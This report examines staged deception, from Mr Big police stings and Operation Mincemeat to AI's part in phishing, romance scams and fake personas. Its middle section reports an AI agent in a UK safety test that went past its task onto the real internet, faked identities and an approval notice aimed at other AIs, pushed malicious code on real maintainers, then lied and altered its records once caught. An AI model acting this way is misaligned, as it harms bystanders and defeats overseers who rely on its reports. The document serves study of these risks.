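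The police tried both argument and staging on Nelson Hart, so his case allows a rough comparison of the two. His three-year-old twin daughters drowned in a Newfoundland lake in August 2002, and the police believed he had killed them. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, they questioned him for about eight hours that September, telling him they had no doubt of his guilt and urging him to confess. He refused. Two weeks later he changed his story, saying he had had an epileptic seizure at the lake, but he still did not admit to killing his daughters.

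Two years later, officers watched Hart for several weeks. They learned that he lived on welfare and rarely went out, and only with his wife. In February 2005 an officer approached him outside a convenience store, asked for help finding a missing sister and paid him $50. The officer then mentioned that his haulage company needed a driver.

Hart gave his side of what followed in a filing to the Supreme Court of Canada. In the first 14 scenes, the business appeared lawful. Within two weeks he had received over $2,200 in cash, when a childless couple on welfare got at most $968 a month. By then he was also hugging one of the officers and telling him that he loved him. The officers told him that bringing his wife on trips showed a lack of trust. Once he had learned that the business was criminal, they made clear that he should keep its secrets from her. She was the person most likely to say that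 something was odd, and they had deliberately reduced her involvement.

Canadian Lawyer (2014) reported that the operation lasted four months and included 63 scenes. After two months and more than 30 scenes, Hart and an officer were boasting about violence when Hart said he had killed his daughters. Later he told Mr Big that the deaths were an accident. Mr Big called this a lie and kept pressing, and Hart confessed. A jury convicted him of murder.

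This was partly persuasion and partly something closer to bribery. The scenes gave Hart staged evidence to judge, which deceived him into thinking that the gang existed and that a confession would be safe. The pay and the promise of membership then gave him a reason to confess whether or not the confession was true. The pay was real money, as The Tyee's *Canadian Police Rethink Mr Big Method* (2018) points out, although other parts of such scenes, even the blood, may be fake. His case is therefore better evidence that staging can make someone believe in an invented world than that it can change someone's mind about a question they have already considered.

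### What a confession is worth

In *R. v. Hart* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada excluded all three of Hart's confessions. It found that the operation had given him an "overwhelming incentive to confess, either truthfully or falsely". His descriptions of the killings were inconsistent, and no other evidence confirmed them.

The court's reasoning fits the arithmetic of the five sources. A confession is strong evidence of guilt only if a guilty person is much more likely to make it than an innocent one. Suppose, using invented figures, that after four months in the gang a guilty man would confess nine times in ten and an innocent man eight times in ten. The confession then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 9/8. The officers could get a confession without learning much about the crime, and a jury that didn't understand the pressures behind it might reach a false conclusion.

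Research on false confessions supports this worry. The Supreme Court of Canada drew on American studies showing that young people and people with mental illnesses or disabilities are much more likely to confess falsely. Juries may find a confession convincing because it includes details that the police never published, but Lutes points out that suspects can learn such details from earlier police interviews.

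Kyle Unger's case shows how such a confession can mislead a court. In June 1991 two officers pretended that their car had broken down outside the farm where he worked. *The RCMP's Use of Mr. Big* (Puddister and Riddell, 2010) describes how he admitted to a murder, took the officers to the scene and bragged to a friend about joining the gang. He was convicted on the confession and on hair evidence that later proved unreliable, and received a life sentence. In 2009 the justice minister ordered a new trial, prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, and the court acquitted him. The Supreme Court said in 2014 that no one had yet established a wrongful conviction from a Mr Big operation, but it named Unger's case as a reason for concern, according to York University's *A New Standard for "Mr. Big" Confessions* (2014).

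It is hard to say how often Mr Big operations succeed. B.C. RCMP report that 75 per cent end with the police either charging or clearing the person, that the rest remain unresolved, and that over 95 per cent of prosecutions lead to convictions. The 75 per cent includes people the police cleared, so Lutes is wrong to give it as a confession rate. He also cites two academic studies, with conviction rates of 88 per cent in 81 cases and 91.5 per cent in 153.

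None of these figures measures the share of suspects who believed the gang was real. A man could believe it and still deny the murder, perhaps because he was innocent, and his case might then count as cleared or unresolved. Conviction rates are an even less direct measure, because they depend on what happens in court months after the deception ends.

### Operation Mincemeat

Hart was isolated and had no reason to expect a deception on this scale. British officers fooled German intelligence in 1943, even though a wartime intelligence service expects deception all the time. The Allies had taken North Africa and planned to invade Sicily next, but wanted the Germans to defend other places.

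The scheme was based on a real accident. In September 1942 an aircraft crashed off Cadiz, killing everyone on board, including a courier carrying details of the coming invasion of North Africa. Downing explains in *The corpse that fooled Hitler* that the Spanish authorities recovered the bodies and returned them to the British. Charles Cholmondeley, an intelligence officer, proposed planting false papers on a corpse and making it look like the victim of another crash. According to the National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*, the committee responsible for British double agents rejected the idea, but its chairman had the naval intelligence officer Ewen Montagu help develop it.

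The officers obtained the body of Glyndwr Michael, a vagrant who had died after eating rat poison, and dressed him as an invented Royal Marines officer, William Martin. According to the University of Plymouth, they then put him into the sea off Spain, hoping the Spanish would pass his papers to the Germans. The papers included a letter from London to a senior officer in Tunisia implying that the Allies would attack Greece and Sardinia.

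The Germans got copies of the papers through Spanish contacts and believed them. Because of that route, the papers seemed to be a secret that German agents had obtained rather than something the British wanted Germany to read. Nobody in the typed experiments could gain this advantage, because every participant knew that the other person was trying to tell them something. The British could also read some German messages, which let them learn that the trick had worked before they relied on it.

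The history writer Andrews credits the letter with letting Hitler move troops from France to Greece. That is probably too much credit, because other British deceptions also pointed towards Greece and Hitler already feared an attack in the Balkans. Staging is much easier when the target already half believes the conclusion. If the minister in the example had started out thinking the adviser was 50 per cent likely to be disloyal, any one of the five sources alone would have raised that to 80 per cent.

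The deception took months to prepare and approve. According to the website History Draft, Montagu and Cholmondeley filed their plan on 4 February 1943, and the military chiefs agreed to it on 13 April, then sent it to Churchill for final approval. A submarine released the body on 30 April.

### Labour, money and AI

| Deception | People | Time | Cost | Success rate | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
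| Long con | Two or more swindlers and a cast of helpers | Days or weeks | Rent and wages, no reliable total | Unknown | Wealthy travellers open to a dishonest profit |
| Fake trading site | One or more writers per victim, plus people to run the site | Weeks or months | Unknown per victim | Unknown, probably tiny per person contacted | Anyone who replies |
| Mr Big | A team of undercover officers | Usually months, four in Hart's case | Over $150,000 on one estimate, $413,268 in Hart's case | 75% cleared or charged, which does not measure belief | Suspects the police could not otherwise charge |
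| Mincemeat | Two main planners, their superiors and a submarine crew | About 12 weeks from plan to release | Unknown | One attempt, which the Germans believed | The German high command |

The deceivers who could choose their targets could work cheaply and give up on anyone who became suspicious. Those who needed a particular target, as in the Mr Big operations and Mincemeat, had the backing of a state. A persuader who wants to turn a particular minister against a particular adviser is in the same position as this second group, because it cannot move on to a more trusting minister.

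Hart received just over $15,000, less than 4 per cent of the money spent on the operation. Most of the rest presumably paid for the officers' time, travel, hotels and surveillance. An AI system could do some of the officers' work for much less. It could plan 63 scenes, remember what each character had told the suspect, and answer his calls at any hour. It could also write the personal letters and official documents that give an invented person a past.

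An AI system could probably reduce the cost of a fake trading site more than that of the other deceptions, since the victim sees only messages and a website. Deceivers can also do serious damage through an invented person whom nobody meets. In the XZ Utils case, they used one for over two years to win the trust of the maintainer of a widely used piece of software. Sustaining a deception for that long is much easier for a machine that can run many campaigns at once than for a human.

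Physical presence is harder to replace. The officers ate with Hart, hugged him and staged an assault in front of him. A voice or video call may replace some meetings, but it cannot fill a betting shop with people or put a corpse into the sea. A free AI system could hire people for such jobs, though each of them might become suspicious, talk to someone else or perform badly. The officers had training, legal backing and a common purpose. A private group that tried to copy their operation might have a common purpose, but it would lack the training and legal backing.

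Official records are another obstacle. Anyone can forge a court judgment, but putting it into the court's own files takes an insider or a break-in. The officers behind Mincemeat had the advantage of working for the government whose letters they were faking.

Cheap fakery also works against the deceiver, because it gives people more reason to be suspicious. A policy institute with a website and a long report used to be evidence that somebody had spent real money on it, which was a reason to take it seriously. If an AI system can produce ten such institutes in an afternoon, a sensible minister should put the chance that all five sources have a single author above 5 per cent, and the sources then lose most of their value as evidence. This protects only people who have become more suspicious. There may be a long and profitable period in which fakes are already cheap but most targets still judge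 them by the old standard.

### Missing failures

All these cases come from a record that overrepresents successful operations. Canadian police refuse to discuss the Mr Big technique, so most public knowledge of it comes from trials. The Tyee's *Mr Big* (2012) notes that every successful operation is eventually used in court, and that over 100 transcripts are available. A suspect who sees through the gang and stops answering the phone may leave no public trace.

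Puddister and Riddell list nine failures between 1996 and 2007, in which prosecutors withdrew charges or courts acquitted the suspect or excluded the confession. One was the operation against Jason Dix, which two researchers consider the clearest example of the technique's faults, according to Fernwood Publishing's *Book pokes holes in controversial “Mr. Big” police technique*. But these operations failed in court, and a suspect whose confession was excluded may never have doubted that the gang was real.

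Apparent successes can also become doubtful much later. Unger's conviction stood for 17 years. A man named Skiffington is still challenging his conviction in a 1994 Mr Big case. The latest ruling reported in Law360 Canada's *B.C. Court of Appeal decides procedural issue, bringing 1994 Mr. Big case* settled only how the appeal should proceed.

Wartime history has a similar bias. Mincemeat inspired books and two films because it worked, and it would be little known if the Germans had ignored the papers on the corpse. The record also omits the most successful deceptions, which nobody discovered. The target of a Mr Big operation learns of the deception when the police arrest him, and the victim of a trading scam finds out when the money fails to arrive, but a minister who dismissed a loyal adviser on staged evidence might never find out. Because both failures and undiscovered successes are missing,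 known cases cannot provide a success rate for staging in general, and they could make it look either more or less effective than it is. They show that staging can sometimes work where direct pressure has failed, as it did with Hart, who resisted eight hours of accusation and later confessed to undercover officers posing as his friends.

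## Has an AI agent tried to deceive people on its own initiative?

At least one has. In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented several people to get a stranger to accept a harmful change to some software. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, though people have directed AI systems to deceive others many times. The attempt failed, and it happened during a test that made such behaviour easier.

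The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also took part in the debater experiments, was measuring how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to break into a cyber range, a simulated company network, and find a target, such as protected data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access, as a human attacker would, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour. Neither developer sells its model without these filters.

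On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour and reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models. In 10 runs, agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 across its 35 runs.

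Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some were not aimed at a person. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, for example, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent signed up with six internet providers and used their services to attack the test network.

### The worst run

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduces the institute's timeline. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to its task. It found a public project and treated it as part of the exercise, although the project's two developers had nothing to do with the test. It then opened an account under an invented identity and proposed a change that looked like a routine fix but contained hidden malicious code.

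On a project like this, outsiders can propose changes, but a maintainer, someone who looks after the code, has to approve them, so the agent had to persuade one. It studied the maintainers' public profiles and emailed both of them under invented names. It also posted a fake automated notice that the change had already been approved. The notice was meant for other AI systems that might read the page.

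A member of the public became suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned everyone that it was malware. The agent denied this and prepared a second account to back up the first. A summary of its reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before posting, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The second account then claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it for the "independent verification".

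The agent also tried to hide what it had done. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes how it rewrote the history of its code and called the malicious part an accident. It said it had fixed the mistake, but iTnews reports that it had only swapped in a different harmful version. It considered starting again under a new identity. A maintainer refused the code change.

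The invented reviewer was of little use because people could check the code themselves. The minister cannot easily check whether an adviser is disloyal, but anyone with the right skills can read code or run it safely. UK AISI nevertheless warns that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. The person who tested the code had taken precautions, and someone less careful might have run it on an ordinary computer.

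Earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also affected real computer systems but did not involve deceiving people, according to the institute's comparison in The Record. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had previously documented AI systems deceiving automated graders rather than people.

### The XZ Utils case

Human attackers had already used fake supporters against a software maintainer, with far more success. Lasse Collin was the unpaid maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression programs included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements.

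In the spring of 2022, other people Collin did not know started complaining on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By early 2023, Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden back door that would have let its makers into computers running that version. Linux distributors then received messages under other unfamiliar names urging them to adopt it.

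Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the back door on 29 March 2024 after investigating why remote logins to his machine took about half a second longer than they should. By then the back door was in several test versions of Linux but had reached few of the finished versions that most people use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or proved that whoever was behind Jia Tan also controlled the accounts that complained, though most people who have written about it assume so.

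| | XZ Utils | AISI case |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 29 months | 34.5 hours |
| Patience | Over two years of useful work before the back door | Harmful code within the first day and a half |
| Personas | A contributor with a real record of work, and apparent supporters who pressed the maintainer | New accounts and email identities that vouched for the change and for each other |
| Outcome | The maintainer shared control of the project, and the back door reached test versions | The maintainer refused the change |
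| Discovery | An engineer noticed slow logins after the release | A member of the public tested the code before anyone approved it |

The XZ Utils campaign lasted about 600 times as long, and whoever ran it used the time to earn trust. Collin had good reason to think well of Jia Tan, who had done a lot of work he had no time for. The complaints were also partly true, since he was overworked and progress was slow. The AI agent had no such record. Its accounts were new, and the only person who spoke up for the change was another stranger with an equally new account.

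The agent also misunderstood its own situation. It had chosen the project because of coincidental matches, so even if the maintainer had approved the change, the agent would probably have been no closer to solving its task. The people behind the XZ Utils attack, by contrast, chose a program that was installed on a great many of the computers they could have wanted to reach, and its only active maintainer was tired.

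It is less clear that the agent was incapable of patience, because its exercise would end within days and nothing in the task rewarded waiting. In a separate run, another Mythos 5 agent left its account details and instructions in a public place, where later agents found and used them. This is a crude way for a campaign to continue after the agent that began it has stopped, but it does not show that an agent can spend two years being helpful without giving itself away.

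### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

If the agent thought the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise, its conduct would show little about its willingness to deceive real people. The institute said in August that its analysis gave a "mixed picture". The agent had reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably real, but iTnews reports that it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

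A smaller Anthropic model was summarising the agent's reasoning for the institute. At one point it appeared to refuse, writing that it would not help with plans involving social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), but it then resumed summarising. According to The Record, the institute thought this supported the view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. The apparent refusal is good evidence that another model treated the plan as deception, but it doesn't settle whether the agent thought there was a real person to deceive.

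Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. In the original run, these summaries had described real people with words such as "persona", so the agent repeatedly carried its mistake forward. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the harmful change and made its wording neutral. They then added between 0 and 16 statements implying or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was live.

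Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary. Another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers also separately asked the model direct questions about the situation. Once the summary had about four added statements, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 trials, even with all 16 statements in the summary.

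If the attack had been an honest mistake, it should have stopped once the model had the correct information, so the false belief cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attack continued in only 3 of 25 trials. The explicit prohibition did much more to stop Mythos 5 than facts about whom it would harm. Its restraint seems to depend on someone having forbidden the specific action in advance.

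Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", because they found the model making clearly invalid arguments for carrying on but none against it. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often pointed to a file in the project intended for AI coding assistants and inferred that the exercise's designers had planted it as bait, though many human programmers have such a file. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although 2026 was the correct year.

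They think the motive was probably to finish the task, but found other motives hard to assess. Much of their evidence is what the model wrote while reasoning or answering questions, and they could not verify that it accurately described what drove the model's behaviour.

Anthropic changed its mind about a similar question. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models, wrongly connected to the internet during tests, had broken into real systems. It said the models seemed to have believed these systems were part of a simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely, it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing, and regards Mythos 5 as the most worrying case. That assessment did not cover the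 AISI incident, but the incident involved the same model and a similar kind of task.

### How much was due to the test?

The institute accepts that its own choices contributed to the behaviour. It provided internet access, removed the filters and had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. However, agents sometimes took unauthorised action even when they had the instructions needed for the intended solution. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets.

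It is also unclear what the agents had been told not to do. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the institute's technical report as saying that they had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". But eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that, according to OpenAI, the two actions by its model used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited. The prompt may have set some general limit without mentioning deception, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

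Anthropic confirmed that its agent had created the fake identities and said that it was investigating with the institute. It stressed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that the model had been running without cyber safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access. Anthropic has said of its own four incidents that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking the model to conduct a cyberattack.

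Some commentators wondered whether the run of incidents was a stunt to advertise the models' power. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* points out that this charge is harder to make against a government body than against a company with a product to sell.

A better objection is that the institute had asked for an attack. Human security testers often send deceptive emails, with their client's permission, because tricking people is a standard way into a network. A model trained on accounts of hacking will have been trained on many examples of this. The agent chose deception without being told to, but as a means to an adversarial goal that people had set. It would be much more surprising if an agent asked to organise a conference invented people to get a better price from the hotel.

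The test conditions explain why the agent could reach real people and why nothing stopped it sooner, but they don't fully explain why it kept lying after a stranger exposed it, or why clear information about the maintainer made so little difference in the later trials.

To find out whether the run was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. They counted how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

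| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These figures count attempted attacks, and not every attack required deceiving anyone. The researchers recorded separately whether a model created a fake identity and whether it influenced a human reviewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 per cent of runs and influenced a reviewer in only 6 per cent, though many of its runs ended early because it had used up its memory. The two figures were closer together for the other models.

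When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to open an email account. It might therefore attack more often where accounts are easier to get. The newer Anthropic models more often gave harm or the limits of the task as their reason for stopping. They also suspected much more often that they were being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. They may therefore behave better in general, or only when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may not predict what it would do to real people.

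The incident and the later trials are fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 was willing to deceive people when a hard hacking task seemed to require it. They are weak evidence of its skill at deception. The agent could set up personas, time their messages and keep a story going for a day and a half, but it picked the wrong target and persuaded neither maintainer. The simulations add little evidence of skill because they involved no real people to persuade.

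### Before and after July 2026

The best-known earlier case is from 2023. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the evaluation team that later became METR study whether the model could act independently. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. It exchanged messages with a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

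The evaluators had not told GPT-4 to give that excuse, but they had guided it a good deal. A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser, which the model could not do. GPT-4 told one plausible lie in answer to a direct question, as part of a plan that was partly the researcher's. The 2026 agent, by contrast, found its own targets, opened its own accounts and kept inventing support for its story after someone challenged it.

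In another case, outside any laboratory test, an AI agent published a blog post in February 2026 attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the graph-drawing software Matplotlib, after he rejected its proposed code change. The post accused him of prejudice against AI and speculated about his motives. The agent's anonymous operator, who had given it a combative personality, later said they had not told it to write the post, but nobody has independently confirmed this. Even if the agent acted alone, this was closer to public pressure than to the deceptions in the AISI case, because the agent did not pretend to be human or invent supporters.

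The incidents disclosed since July mostly concern attacks on computer systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite cases involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google as evidence that models from more than one developer will attack real targets. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training environments and other sources for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. In those four, its models did not work with other agents or try to hide what they had done, whereas the agent in the AISI case altered its own record after a stranger caught it.

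## Which parts of a long deception can AI systems already carry out?

AI systems can already do many of the separate tasks in a long deception, at least for a short time or with people supervising them. They have researched strangers, written to them convincingly, befriended them for a week and imitated voices. Nobody has publicly shown a single system doing all of this for months against one chosen person.

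In the minister's case, a system working alone would have to research the minister and the adviser, get someone in the office to trust one of its personas, and produce the institute's report and website. It would also have to keep the invented constituents' stories consistent and change its plan if staff started asking who ran the institute. Researchers have closely studied the first contact with a target, but they know much less about what happens once a target becomes suspicious.

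### Researching a target and making contact

Most of the evidence on first approaches comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. Spear phishing, which is tailored to one person, suits experiments because researchers can count how many people click.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI agent searched the web for information about participants and wrote profiles, 88 per cent of which were accurate and useful. Another model turned each profile into an email. The link was clicked by 54 per cent of recipients, the same share as for emails written by human experts. When a person could improve the AI's work, the figure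 was 56 per cent.

The experts, however, wrote one email for their whole group of about 25 people, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. An expert writing to a single target could probably do better. The groups were also small enough that one more click would change a rate by about 4 percentage points. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates, so it adds no evidence about newer models.

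Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a much bigger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). Given only an email address, their software looked it up online, summarised what it found about the person, chose one of several invented senders and wrote the email, all for about 3 cents. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote to 100 other employees, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email.

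| Trial | Generic email | Personalised by AI | Written by a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 volunteers | 12% clicked | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 employees | about 4% | 10% | 24% |

The two trials reached different results on whether AI can match an expert, and neither tested a frontier model of 2026. Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately, and stronger models would probably have done better. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The expert and the models worked from the same kind of material, so the gap in their results came from how well each used it.

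The claim that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate is probably too strong. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, but most people who got a generic one had none. Among the 600 employees who had public information but got a generic email, click rates averaged about 6 per cent. Compared with that group, personalisation less than doubled the click rate.

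Having more information about a person did not help. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on the AI's emails 6.3 per cent of the time, about half the rate of the others. They may have been more careful, but the models also tended to write vaguer emails when given a long profile. A minister would pose the same difficulty, because there is so much to read about them.

A deceptive message also needs personal details that fit its target. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails built around their own jobs. When the email mentioned only the workplace, 32 per cent said they would open the link, compared with 43 per cent when it also included their duties, a colleague and a shared project. But a third of the participants' remarks about personal details were negative, usually because something was wrong or vague.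 Participants also distrusted requests that would normally have come by phone or office chat. Since they knew the emails were fake, the study is better evidence about what makes an email plausible than about how many people would fall for it. Similarly, in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), seven of the ten AI emails that readers found most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten they found least suspicious.

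Personal information made political arguments only slightly more persuasive in the conversation experiments. It matters more in phishing because it supports the sender's claim to be a colleague or a conference organiser. But people can click on a link in a moment of inattention, so click rates are a poor guide to how many would act on a false story after thinking it over.

### Gaining trust over a week

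In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested the befriending stage of a romance scam. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a human with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. Both followed daily plans based on real scammers' manuals, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

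On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 per cent of volunteers and the humans with 18 per cent. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and several described it as a good listener. They sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages.

The agent made mistakes that might have exposed it. It forgot one person's name and introduced itself to someone a second time, but people accepted its apology for being forgetful. Some volunteers wondered whether they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them decided they were not. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, so the conversations had contained clues.

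The result is striking but fragile. The difference in compliance is about six people, and the AI and the humans recommended different apps, one for productivity and the other a puzzle game. The human partners had far less practice than real scammers. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so neither partner had to work to keep a stranger interested. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

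Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside the scam industry, most of them trafficking survivors. All 34 interviewed after mid-2024 said workers used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies from the chat history. Nobody described a scam in which AI handled the whole friendship by itself. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

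In one scam operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. AI could in principle take over most of that work. But the bosses left the last stage, when the victim sends large sums, to their most experienced people, because it requires improvising when a victim resists and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

A company might not notice that its model was running such a friendship. Researchers had a model write 250 week-long scam conversations and ran them through three commercial content filters. The filters flagged some of the conversations, but always for an innocent remark. The messages in the early weeks of a romance scam look harmless when read one at a time.

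### Invented people on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas on people who had not agreed to take part in a study. Over about four months in late 2024 and early 2025, they secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

The comments often relied on invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that these included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The most successful version, which tailored its replies to the poster's characteristics, had a success rate of 18 per cent, according to The Decoder. The researchers' draft gives rates of 17 per cent for a version without this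 tailoring and about 3 per cent for ordinary users.

The study had no proper control group for that comparison, which makes the AI look about six times as persuasive as people. The ordinary replies were written at other times and on other posts, and many of the users who wrote them may have made little effort. A fair test would have assigned each post at random to the AI or to a motivated human writer. The study also had no matched set of comments without invented life stories, so we can't tell from the data how much the lies contributed.

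People also did part of the work. They set up the accounts and, as heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports, checked every comment before posting it. Users apparently did not notice that the commenters were invented, but Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The filters may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to what they wrote.

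The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. The researchers said that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that a university body had approved the work. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send the researchers formal legal demands. The researchers abandoned plans to publish, so the figures come from a draft that no journal has reviewed.

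### Voices, faces and documents

The best-known video fraud took place in early 2024. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong doubted an email that claimed to come from the firm's finance chief. The employee then joined a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fakes, and was convinced enough to send the criminals about $25 million. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings, and that the fakes gave instructions without holding a real conversation. AI generated the faces and voices, but people planned the fraud and moved the money. Like the five sources in the minister's case, the call was persuasive because several people the employee knew seemed to confirm the request independently.

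Copying a voice has since become quick and cheap. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), the journalist Evan Ratliff says that a minute or two of recorded speech is enough for a fairly good copy. A copy of his own voice passed his bank's voice check. But his wife immediately recognised an early version as fake, and he finds that even good copies are often recognisable as fake in conversation. Ratliff also keeps a telephone line to attract scammers, and says that many of their calls now start with an AI voice before a person takes over.

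Scam compounds use faked faces in much the same limited way. The workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described face-swapping as routine in brief calls meant to prove that a persona was real. The interviews don't show how well a faked face would hold up for an hour with someone who knew the real person.

AI makes less difference to fake websites, which were already cheap. One scam worker said a copy of a trading platform cost a little over $200. Researchers cited by Heiding and colleagues have explored using ChatGPT to copy websites. That work tests whether the site can be built, but a campaign also needs the target to trust it. Language models can write fake documents even more easily, but this doesn't make it easier to plant them in official records.

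### AI in real campaigns

AI developers' threat reports describe longer campaigns in which people used AI to deceive others. In April 2025, Anthropic reported on a commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. The service used Anthropic's model Claude to write for these personas and to decide when each should like, share or comment on other people's posts. Human operators chose the political aims and sold the service to clients. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but no post spread widely, and Anthropic had no measure of whether anyone changed their mind.

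OpenAI described a smaller version of the same trick in June 2025. A network of accounts used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments beneath them, which made it look as if people were having a discussion. This takes little coordination, because the personas only have to seem like different people to a passing reader. The invented constituents in the minister's case would need addresses, histories and opinions that stayed consistent when someone compared their letters.

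Employment fraud requires one persona to last much longer. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent careers, pass technical interviews and do the jobs they got at large American technology companies. Some could not write basic code or professional English without help. Claude therefore did much of the work that kept the persona believable, but people still ran the scheme and collected the wages.

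Such schemes also need someone in the right country. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping overseas workers pose as US residents at more than 300 companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so the workers seemed to be logging in from there. Her scheme began in 2020, before language models could have passed the interviews, but it would still need someone in the US to keep the laptops today.

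These reports cover only the misuse that developers detected and chose to disclose. They would not include an operation that used a privately run model or was careful enough to escape notice.

### Joining the tasks together

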